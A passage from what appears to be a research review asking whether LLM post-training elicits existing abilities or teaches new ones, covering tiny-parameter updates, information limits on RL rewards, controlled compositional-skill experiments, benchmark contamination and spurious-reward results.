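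The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers point out that both models' post-training data included GSM8K's training problems. Both models had also been through mid-training by then. A program for one task is also far smaller than real post-training, which took about 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family.

### Good performance at a low price

The main objection to the SAH in the fine-tuning literature is that scores keep rising with more data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that they define the SAH as the claim that reaching good performance takes little information, not that performance soon stops improving, so the last few points on a task could take any amount of information. They couldn't get Olmo 3 32B much above 78.4% on GSM8K even with their largest programs, and suspect that saturating the benchmark would take considerably more information.

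This answers the scaling argument well, but it replaces the original hypothesis more than it defends it. Zhou and colleagues' claim was about where a model's knowledge and capabilities come from, while the new version is about how long a program has to be. A short program can still contain something the model lacked. In the earlier example, a private library function is named with ten random letters. A model could practically never guess the name, yet it takes only 47 bits to write down. A model that learns this name in post-training has gained new knowledge in the original sense, even though the adaptation is small by the new measure.

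Vergara-Browne and colleagues also don't say how short a program has to be, or how good the performance, for adaptation to count as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose. As a result, no single experiment can refute the hypothesis. Researchers who do set a threshold can reach the opposite conclusion. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose work Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss, counted knowledge as superficial only if retraining the model's output layer was enough to bring it out, and concluded that GSM8K requires more than that.

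The new version works well for comparing how easily different models can be adapted, which matters to anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights.

### Training thirteen numbers

The most extreme results come from training very few parameters. The standard method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each weight matrix $W$ unchanged, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only those two matrices. Even at its smallest setting, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in Llama-3.1-8B.

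Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower with a method they call TinyLoRA:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard factorisation of $W$, and the $P_i$ are random matrices. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many layers can share. With 13 numbers at 16 bits each, the whole update takes 26 bytes.

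They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way with GRPO on the hardest level of a mathematics training set:

| Parameters trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| all 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters recovered about two thirds of the average gain from training all of them, and training 196 recovered 87%. The first and last rows of the table come from another project's measurements, so small differences may reflect the set-up. In the paper's headline result, from a separate run on GSM8K alone, the score rose from 76% to 91%. But the table lists the same model at 88.2% before any training, so training 13 parameters added either 15 points or about 4, depending on which starting score is right.

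Even with that doubt, the result on MATH500 is hard to explain unless the model already had most of the mathematics. An update of 208 bits is too small to hold a collection of methods. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) found that language models store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the update's 13 parameters would hold 26 bits, less than the name of the library function takes. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already in the model and that only the style of its answers has to change, perhaps by making them longer.

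But as in LIMO and s1, the starting model had already been through post-training, so the experiment shows only how few parameters a last round of reinforcement learning needs. Llama models responded much less than Qwen, barely improving with fewer than five parameters and needing about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues think Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. They tested only mathematics.

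*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports similar results over a wider range of tasks and model families. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the pre-trained and the fully fine-tuned model. Closing 95% of the gap required training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

SFT did much worse than reinforcement learning with so few parameters. Training 13 parameters brought the model to 83% on GSM8K with SFT and 91% with GRPO. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that SFT uses up the limited capacity by making the model reproduce every token of an example, including wording irrelevant to the answer. In reinforcement learning, only the reward separates good attempts from bad ones.

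### At most one bit per attempt

The reward in RLVR contains very little information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at the company, gives a short argument for a limit. Each update is the product of a direction, which makes the attempt more likely, and an advantage, which is how much better the attempt scored than the rest of its group. The model writes the attempt without seeing the answer key, so the direction can't contain anything new about which answers are right. All of that information has to come through the advantage:

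$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\mathrm{Adv})$$

The left side is the information that the update $G$ contains about the unknown reward function $R$, given the training so far. The right side is the entropy of the advantage, which is the average amount one learns from finding out its value. If a program marks each attempt right or wrong, an attempt adds at most one bit.

In Thinking Machines' run on MATH, about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each could supply at most 320,000 bits, or one bit per attempt. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's roughly 5.3 million attempts could supply at most 5.3 million bits, which is less than 700 kilobytes. Thinking Machines therefore predicted that LoRA would have more than enough capacity for reinforcement learning. In its experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at the smallest setting. This was also true with Llama-3.1-8B, which the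 researchers chose because Qwen's pre-training had included a lot of mathematics.

For the main runs by Cheng and colleagues, multiplying steps, prompts per step and attempts per prompt gives a limit of

$$200 \times 512 \times 16 = 1{,}638{,}400 \text{ bits} \approx 205 \text{ kilobytes}$$

At two bits per parameter, their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model could store about 17,000 times as much.

The true amount is lower, because a mark carries a full bit only when right and wrong are equally likely. The average is 0.47 bits per attempt at a success rate of 10%, 0.08 bits at 1%, and zero if the model never succeeds. If every problem in the run had a 10% success rate, the total would be about 96 kilobytes.

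Donoway and colleagues warn that a single yes-or-no label can provide more than one bit of information. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally plausible and only one of them predicts "yes" for some input. A "yes" identifies the rule, which provides ten bits, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring. A "no" eliminates just one rule, so the average is about 0.01 bits. The one-bit limit still holds on average, but a rare success can provide far more information than a failure.

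The answer key also sets a limit, which doesn't depend on the number of attempts. A program works out every mark by comparing an attempt with the key, so the marks together can't contain more information than the key does. If the answers to Cheng and colleagues' 48,000 mathematics problems were all whole numbers from 0 to 999, the key would come to about 478,000 bits, or 60 kilobytes. None of these figures includes the problems, which also affect what the model practises. Thinking Machines estimates that training text usually takes about one bit per token to encode, so 48,000 problems of 60 tokens each (an assumed length) would add about 360 kilobytes.

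The long solutions in OpenThoughts averaged more than 11,000 tokens. By the same estimate, a thousand of them could contain over 11 million bits, twice the limit for the whole R1-Zero run. Much of that is incidental wording, but training on them still leaves far more room to teach something new than one might expect from so few examples.

### Measuring elicitation in bits

Donoway and colleagues propose a way to count only the information that helps on new examples, which they call excess description length (EDL). During the first pass over the data, one records how many bits the model needs to encode each answer before training on it. From each of these numbers, one subtracts the average cost of a new answer under the finished model:

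$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\big]$$

where $\ell_i$ is the cost of the $i$-th answer and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average cost on held-out examples. If the labels are coin flips, each costs one bit both before and after training, so the EDL is zero even if the model memorises all of them.

Two models can start and finish training with the same scores but have very different EDLs. In an invented example, both need 3.2 bits per answer before training on 1,000 examples and 0.2 bits afterwards. One makes the whole improvement after five examples, which looks like elicitation. Its excess is 3 bits on each of those five, so its EDL is 15 bits. The other improves steadily over all 1,000, which looks like teaching. Its excess averages 1.5 bits per example, so its EDL is 1,500 bits.

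When training teaches a new skill, the information gained per example may also follow a characteristic pattern. If a skill has 100 parts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to see every part. In a simple model of this process, the information gained per example rises as the last parts appear, then falls. This rise does not occur when a few examples are enough to pick out an ability the language model already has.

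*Bits That Count* (2026) tests EDL on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance, and sometimes takes only a single example. In controlled experiments, the pattern depended on whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand. These experiments are the best support here for inferring elicitation from a small number of bits, because the experimenters varied the model's prior knowledge instead of guessing at it. But Donoway and colleagues define EDL for supervised learning, where every example has a correct label. RLVR has no such labels, so EDL doesn't apply directly to the kind of training most in dispute.

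### What computation can build

Training can teach a new skill while adding little information, as board games show. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started with a randomly initialised network and the rules of chess. It played many millions of games against itself and learned to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. The rules and the training procedure fit in a short program. Strong chess therefore has low task complexity given the random network, even though that network couldn't play chess at all.

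The definition allows this because it ignores running time. Vergara-Browne and colleagues state that they measure only the final program, not the procedure that produced it. A program that contains training data may do a lot of computing before it answers its first question. In 1988, the computer scientist Charles Bennett named the missing quantity logical depth, which is roughly how long an object's shortest description takes to run. AlphaZero's trained network has great logical depth because its short description takes a long time to run.

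The one-bit argument has the same gap. It limits how much the updates can reveal about the answer key, but not how much the model can work out by solving problems. Each attempt may contain thousands of tokens of the model's own calculation, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. A student who hears only "right" or "wrong" can become much better at mathematics with enough practice, even though the teacher's few bits of feedback don't contain the skill. EDL could also miss this kind of learning. When a model fine-tunes on its own correct solutions, those solutions take few bits to encode because the model wrote them, however much it improves from the practice.

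AlphaZero shows that this can happen, but not that it happens in RLVR. Because AlphaZero played an opponent of equal strength, it had both wins and losses to learn from throughout training, whereas a language model learns nothing from problems it always fails. RLVR runs are also much shorter, which leaves less room to build a skill through practice alone. Cheng and colleagues' models made about 34 attempts at each problem.

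The 13-parameter result is harder to explain this way. Finding those 13 numbers took about 90,000 attempts, but the adapted model needs no further training and does almost the same computation per token as before. It is very hard to believe that 13 numbers could turn a random network into a chess player. A short update that is ready to use is therefore much better evidence for elicitation than a low total of reward bits.

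One test for long reinforcement learning runs is to see how far the finished update can be compressed. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes a suitable method, which trains a model by RLVR with no limit on parameters, then uses distillation to fit the result into a TinyLoRA update of a few kilobytes. If the compressed update keeps the gains, the base model probably contained most of what they required.

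Morris and colleagues' results hint that they won't always survive. On a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, training 392 parameters raised the six-test average from 37.2 to 52.8, while training all the parameters raised it to 59.5. The 6.7-point gap may come from things that 392 parameters can't hold. But Bridgewater also finds that RLVR often gives poor results when it trains a very small update directly, because the rewards are sparse. The gap may therefore exist because the small update was harder to train.

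## Experiments in which everything the model saw in pre-training is known

Nobody can be sure that a public base model lacked a skill before post-training, because its pre-training data are too large to search for every form the skill might take. Some researchers therefore control what the model has learned, either by inventing a task that no pre-training document can contain or by training a small model from scratch on text they generated themselves. They can then leave something out of pre-training and test whether the model learns it in post-training.

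In most of these experiments, the model learns two skills separately but never sees them combined in pre-training. The researchers then test whether post-training teaches it to use them together.

### Combining invented functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that each change a string of text, for example by reordering or filtering its characters. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16, so a model can't learn what each one does from pre-training alone. As an invented example, suppose func_15 reverses a string and func_16 doubles its last letter. Then func_15 turns "clip" into "pilc", and applying func_16 to that gives "pilcc".

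The researchers first had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve single-function problems with the definitions in the prompt. They then removed the definitions and fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions, so it had to memorise all 25 functions. Next, they split the functions into two groups and trained the model with GRPO on problems from one group, where its only feedback was whether the final string was right. The test problems came from the other group, so the model had to combine functions it had never been trained to combine.

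Practice on single functions made the model about 90% accurate on them, but it stayed below 25% on nested pairs and near zero on three or more. If errors were independent, 90% accuracy per function would give 81% on pairs and 73% on threes, so the model was failing at something other than the functions themselves. Practice on pairs raised accuracy to 64% on held-out pairs, from 5% to around 30% on threes, and from 1% to 15% on fours. The training problems in that run never nested more than two functions.

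SFT did much worse. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned another copy of the model on its own correct solutions to the same pairs (rejection fine-tuning), but it reached only 15% on held-out pairs and never passed 2.6% on threes. Li and Liu had asked for this kind of comparison, in which a checker selects the solutions for SFT too. The training method mattered more here than their account would suggest. The experiment doesn't show how well SFT on a stronger model's solutions would have worked.

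In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found the same contrast in a model they had pre-trained on chains of simple symbol-rewriting rules. Rejection fine-tuning helped early and then levelled off. The model trained with reinforcement learning went on to solve held-out problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even when given far more attempts.

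What Llama learned from strings also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After practice on string pairs alone, the model solved 35% of three-step Countdown problems, but only if it had already learned the basic Countdown skills.

### Facts from memory and facts from the prompt

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used invented people instead of invented functions, with thousands of generated biographies linked by 39 relations, such as "spouse" and "business partner". A model can answer some questions from biographies it memorised in training and others from text in the prompt, but a combined question requires both. For example, suppose the model is asked for the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor. It must read in the prompt who the editor is and then recall the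 partner from training.

After SFT on about 181,000 combined questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 90.3% on familiar chains of relations but only 18.4% when the chain included a relation absent from the training questions. The researchers then compared SFT on the two single skills with SFT on some of the combined questions, each as preparation for reinforcement learning on combined questions.

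| Training | Familiar chains | New chains of known relations | Chains with a new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on single skills | 26.8 | 26.9 | 22.4 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 82.0 | 66.7 | 50.5 |
| SFT on combined questions | 71.9 | 60.2 | 26.1 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 79.3 | 67.4 | 33.1 |

Training the model on the single skills first gave it a clear advantage on new relations, and the advantage held up over three repeated runs. Reinforcement learning on the same combined questions helped much less when the model had been taught only one of the two skills, remembering or reading.

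One study concludes that reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills in new ways when it has already mastered each skill, and otherwise only amplifies what the model can already do. The evidence for the second claim is mixed. With Llama-3.2-1B, reinforcement learning after SFT on combined questions raised accuracy on unseen chains of known relations from 41.0% to 71.5%, compared with 58.8% for the model trained on single skills.

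Before reinforcement learning, the single-skills model answered 22.4% of the new-relation questions on one attempt, so it was already combining memory and reading some of the time. The claim that the combined skill was absent beforehand is therefore also too strong. However, the model still trailed its version trained with reinforcement learning after 512 attempts per question, while the model prepared on combined questions caught up with its trained version after 32. This suggests that some questions were out of the single-skills model's practical reach before reinforcement learning.

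An experiment in the paper's appendix weakens the case against SFT. Fine-tuning on a mixture of single-skill and combined questions, with no reinforcement learning, reached 43.3% on new relations, compared with 50.9% for the recommended recipe. Much of SFT's poor performance in the main experiment seems to come from training on combined questions alone.

### The edge of what the model can do

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) ran the most tightly controlled experiments, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems and measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations (Natalia's problem takes two). In the main experiment, pre-training covered problems with two to ten operations. An attempt counted as correct only if every step and the answer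 were right, which removes the lucky guesses that complicate pass@k on public benchmarks.

The pre-trained model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved those with 15 to 20. The researchers then ran GRPO separately on four ranges of difficulty. On problems with two to ten operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 didn't, whichever range the model was trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, at the edge of the model's ability, raised pass@128 on those problems and on the longer ones, by up to 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard helped much less.

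This may explain why results on public models conflict. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which are common in pre-training data, and their base models had little coverage left to gain. Teams that found wider coverage often used tasks that are rare in pre-training data.

By Li and Liu's standard, the gains on problems with 11 to 14 operations are elicitation, since the model could already solve such problems within 128 attempts before post-training. The gains on problems with 15 to 20 operations are a better example of teaching, because the model almost never solved those before post-training and the 11-to-14-operation training set didn't include them.

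Zhang, Neubig and Yue also varied how much of the pre-training data was about a particular setting, such as a school or a zoo. The pre-training problems in that setting all had two operations, while reinforcement learning covered problems with two to 20 operations. When the setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to it. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. If the percentages refer to tokens, 1% is about 100 million tokens, which is a lot of practice with two-operation problems in one setting.

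Ordinary next-token training on edge problems, done as mid-training before reinforcement learning, also helped. With total compute held fixed, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Mid-training can therefore also extend the range of problems a model can solve, and here reinforcement learning worked better when mid-training had already extended that range somewhat.

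*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separated the effects of length and structure using Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle whose solutions can have different shapes. For example, (3 + 5) × (2 + 7) is balanced, while 3 + (5 × (2 + 7)) uses the same numbers but nests to the right, making it right-heavy. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers and with shapes they hadn't trained on. They mastered balanced shapes first and stayed unreliable on right-heavy ones. Shape should have made little difference if the models had only learned to keep going on longer problems.

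### Practising only the single steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that a model can learn to solve long problems without practising them, because small gains on each step multiply. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves a ten-step problem about 0.6% of the time ($0.6^{10}$). Raising per-step reliability to 95% raises that to about 60%.

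To test this, they invented four systems of symbols, each with its own rules for combining them. One imitates the rotors of an Enigma cipher machine. Each letter stands for a number, starting from A = 0, and combining two settings adds the letters position by position, wrapping around after Z, so A,C,Z and B,B,C give B,D,B. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 single operations, then tested them on 800 problems that each chained two to five operations.

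Before training, the models failed many of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least 12.5% of the time, with an average success rate of about 60% on that 22.6%. A model's accuracy on whole problems also correlated with the product of its accuracies on the separate steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. But training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously done well.

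Wang, Li and colleagues count this as new capability because they define a capability by whether the model can solve the problem in practice. Their threshold for "can't solve" is rather loose. In their worked example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. They treat this as never, but the model would have a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. The experiment still supports the argument about step reliability, because the models had practised only single operations.

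### When the parts don't combine by themselves

Other researchers found that practice on single skills did little to improve performance on combinations of them. It left Yuan and colleagues' model with near-zero accuracy on combinations of three functions. In the biography experiment, further reinforcement learning on the two single skills lowered accuracy on familiar chains from 35.2% to 28.4% and raised it by only about four percentage points on new relations. *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark paper, reports strong gains on isolated skills that mostly failed to carry over to problems requiring two at once. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the single skills, but the reverse may not hold.

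The difference probably depends on whether the model can already combine the steps. In the symbol systems, a long problem repeats one kind of operation, like adding a column of numbers. A model that can do one operation and was trained on any arithmetic text can work out what to do next. *OMEGA*'s problems require working out how two different methods fit together. Improving the individual steps is therefore enough only when the model can already combine them.

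Reinforcement learning can remove the other obstacle, but the model must first have seen some examples of skills being combined. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts improved results substantially when SFT had included some two-part chains, but gave no improvement when SFT had covered only the separate skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

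The tension may come from whether each model could earn rewards when reinforcement learning began. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, and their model already solved about 5% of threes, so it must have earned some rewards on pairs from the start. A model that goes straight to chains of three to five parts may earn none. Qu's experiment with digit strings is consistent with this explanation, since two of its models learned nothing from reinforcement learning until SFT gave them their first successes.

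So reinforcement learning depends on the model having each component skill and combining them correctly at least occasionally. None of these experiments shows reinforcement learning teaching a component skill that the model lacked. *OMEGA* also tested problems that require a new kind of solution strategy, and accuracy on them stayed near zero in most settings.

### Learning from wrong solutions

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) studied what SFT and reinforcement learning each contribute. They used OLMo-2-1B, a small base model whose training data are public, and the GSM8K problems. They planted realistic errors in the worked solutions, such as multiplying where the problem calls for division, and carried each error through to the later steps. They varied the type, place and share of errors to make 361 versions of the SFT data. They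 report the share of problems the model solved within two attempts.

After SFT alone, the average score was 43.6% with clean data and 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. After GRPO, every version scored about 60%, and the worst was 1.8 points below the one trained on clean data.

Misra and colleagues then replaced the worked solutions with short examples that had the right layout but no useful content, such as "655 + 115 = 26". SFT on eight of these wrong sums, followed by GRPO, gave 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for GRPO after SFT on the full set of correct solutions and 35.0% for GRPO without any SFT. Eight wrong sums can't have taught the model arithmetic, so they must have taught it how to set out an answer. The researchers conclude that SFT teaches the model the form of an answer and that reinforcement learning improves its reasoning.

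The part about SFT is convincing for this model. The exact scores are less reliable, because training on eight correct sums gave only 60.9%, and it is hard to see why training on false sums would work better. Single runs probably vary by several points. The grader also accepted answers in only one exact layout, which must have lowered the score of the run without SFT. With 32 attempts, that run reached 80.1%, and no other preparation beat it by ten points or more.

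One result suggests that the reinforcement learning uncovered existing reasoning rather than teaching it, though the question remains open. After SFT on the most damaging version of the data, the model solved only about 0.04% of problems in two attempts, yet GRPO raised this to roughly 59%. At that starting rate, a run of 320,000 attempts would contain about 64 correct answers even if the model never improved, so GRPO had a few correct answers to reinforce. SFT had trained the model to give wrong answers without removing its ability to do arithmetic, and reinforcement learning reversed that training.

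A near-zero score before reinforcement learning can therefore hide an ability that earlier fine-tuning suppressed. Llama had surely read a great deal of code with nested functions, but the first stage of the string-function experiment trained it on many solutions that apply one function and stop. Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning sharply reduced errors in which the model ignored the nesting. Some of the gain from practice on pairs of functions may have come from unlearning the first-stage habit of stopping after one.

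### Does a combination count as a new skill?

Yuan and colleagues say yes, defining a new skill as a reasoning strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by combining existing abilities. They point out that cognitive scientists describe human learning in similar terms. If combinations didn't count as new skills, very little would. A proof uses only permitted steps of inference, and a program uses only the commands of its language, yet we don't say that someone who has learned the commands can already program. Their data support this distinction between knowing the parts and being able to combine them, since a model that was 90% accurate on each function failed on most pairs of functions.

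People who favour elicitation can answer that the model had already learned from code and ordinary text how to combine operations, and only had to apply that skill to unfamiliar names. The transfer to Countdown fits this well. A technique specific to string functions wouldn't help with arithmetic, but a general habit of finishing one part and feeding the result into the next would help with both. However, a general skill first learned in post-training would transfer too, so the transfer doesn't show which explanation is right.

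The string problems state which functions to apply and in what order, so the model has to follow a combination but not find one. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* observes that the difficulty in a proof is choosing the relevant lemmas and arranging them into a valid argument. A model that learns to make such choices has gained much more than one that learns to carry out instructions in order. Countdown requires some choice, so the new shapes that Park and colleagues observed are better evidence of a new skill than accuracy on nested strings, even though the puzzle is simple.

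### From small models to large ones

The models in these experiments range from 100 million to about 12 billion parameters, and their tasks have few parts and exact rules. Cheng, Yin and colleagues found the same pattern at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, with a lead of about 13 points on new relations at the largest size. This consistency is encouraging, but the three sizes span only a sixfold range.

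The dependence on component skills and on occasional success should carry over to large models, because it follows from how GRPO works, but the exact numbers probably won't. One percent of Olmo 3's pre-training data would be 55 billion tokens, and a large model surely needs far less than that to adapt to a new setting. Large models have also been trained on so many examples of combined skills that they may combine new ones without reinforcement learning, in which case experiments on small models overstate how much it teaches. On the other hand, developers now train on problems near the limit of what their models can do, which is where Zhang, Neubig and Yue found real gains. The Olmo 3 team, for example, dropped problems that the model always or never solved.

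An experiment on open models of several sizes could settle much of this. Researchers could add an invented subject to mid-training, made up of perhaps 50 operations with meaningless names. One copy of each model would see only single operations, and another would also see combinations. Both would then get the same reinforcement learning on problems that combine half of the operations, and be tested on problems that combine the other half, without being told which operations to use. For comparison, copies without reinforcement learning would get as many attempts at a few test problems as the reinforcement learning run made in total. Mid-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took less than 3% as many GPU-hours as pre-training it, so a large laboratory could afford this experiment. If the copies that saw only single operations gain as much in coverage at large sizes as at small ones, the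 evidence that post-training teaches new skills extends to larger models. If the larger models are already good at combining the operations before reinforcement learning, much of the effect in small models came from limited pre-training.

The subject should also have its own rule for combining operations, so that the model can't reuse one it learned from code. Suppose operations are always applied in reverse alphabetical order by name, and the model isn't told this. Five operations can be ordered in 120 ways, so a base model that guesses would find the right order about once in 120 attempts, and its pass@1024 score would suggest that it could already do the task. But if the post-trained model got the order right every time on new problems, it would have learned a rule that no pre-training document contained.

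## Do the gains carry over to new problems, or only to the benchmark?

A model that has learned a real skill should be able to use it on problems unlike those it trained on. Researchers can guarantee that test problems are new by inventing the tasks, but most of the evidence about larger models comes from public benchmarks, whose problems and solutions have often been on the web for years. A rising score on such a benchmark is good evidence of skill only if the model also improves on tests made of new problems.

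### How contamination misleads

Contamination can make either side of the dispute look right, depending on which training data contain the test problems. If the fine-tuning data include Natalia's problem, the model may answer 72 from memory, making it look as if fine-tuning taught it arithmetic.

If the copies are in the pre-training data, elicitation looks easier than it is. Suppose a base model remembers the solutions to 40 of a benchmark's 100 problems but recalls each one in only a fifth of its attempts, and can't solve the other 60. Its pass@1 is 8% and its pass@64 is 40%. Training that makes the recall reliable raises pass@1 to 40%, but the trained model still solves no problem that the base model couldn't solve in 64 attempts. These scores look just like the result of eliciting mathematical skill, although the model is only recalling solutions it memorized.

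Developers can search their post-training data for copies of test problems. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares each of its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This kind of check can rule out memorization during post-training, but not during the base model's earlier training. Testing on unpublished problems, as Raghavendra and colleagues did with GSM1k, addresses both.

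### Rewards that ignore the right answer

The most surprising evidence comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., June 2025), which used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Only the reward differed between runs. One run rewarded each attempt on a coin toss. Another rewarded any attempt that put an answer in the required box. A third used only training problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that answer.

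| Reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Common wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Rewards assigned at random contain no information about mathematics, yet training on them gave almost three quarters of the MATH500 gain from correct rewards. So the model must already have had whatever produced that gain, which could be a skill or a memory of the test.

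Shao and colleagues argue that the gains come from a skill they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the answers without code. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Without any training, making the model begin with a statement that it would use Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%.

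The same prompt lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points, because that model was worse at mathematics when it wrote code. Nearly all of its gain from training came from problems where it stopped using code. In both models, then, much of the improvement came from switching to a method the model was already better at.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping to explain how random rewards can favour any method. Clipping is a rule in GRPO that limits how far training can move a token's probability from its value when the model wrote the attempt. With a typical limit of 20% of that value, a token that started at 50% can move freely between 40% and 60%, and random rewards push it up and down equally often within that range. Beyond either limit, only pushes back towards the range take effect. A token that started at 85% has a lower limit of 68% and an upper limit of 102%,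 which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore block pushes that would lower this token's probability further, but never those that would raise it, so tokens that the model already favours tend to become more likely still.

When the researchers switched clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably raised scores, which rose or fell by chance. Other researchers doubt this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites work finding that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. The review considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

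Shao and colleagues also tried their rewards on Llama and OLMo models. Spurious rewards almost never improved these models and sometimes made them worse, while correct rewards still improved the OLMo models. Training on a single problem worked well on Qwen but often failed on other model families. In the paper's revised abstract, from February 2026, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen may not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

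### What the Qwen models remember

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Qwen models had memorised the benchmarks. They showed each model the first 60% of each problem and counted how often it wrote the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (an American school contest) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
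| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH500 problems from this incomplete text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen models, it answered only 2% correctly. This is very strong evidence that Qwen's pre-training data contained many of the older problems, often with solutions.

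The 53.6% is also higher than the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues measured for the same model on the complete problems before training. Shao and colleagues used the model's official system prompt, while Wu and colleagues used no chat formatting, which suits a base model better. The starting score in the spurious-rewards experiment was therefore probably much too low, and some of the gain probably came from the model adapting to an unfamiliar format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the same objection to several reinforcement learning papers after comparing their reported scores with official or standardised results. They argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model is given worked examples in the prompt.

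To test the rewards on problems no model could have seen, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions. One example is

$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2$$

which comes to about 8586.0004. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of one length and held back 300. Since the model would almost never match every decimal place, they gave partial credit. For an answer $a$ and a correct value $b$, the reward was

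$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586 to the example earns almost the full reward, and an answer that is off by ten earns about half.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until its average reward exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which shrank as the expressions got longer. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than the model's strength in mathematics, explains the success of spurious rewards on MATH500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorisation shortcuts.

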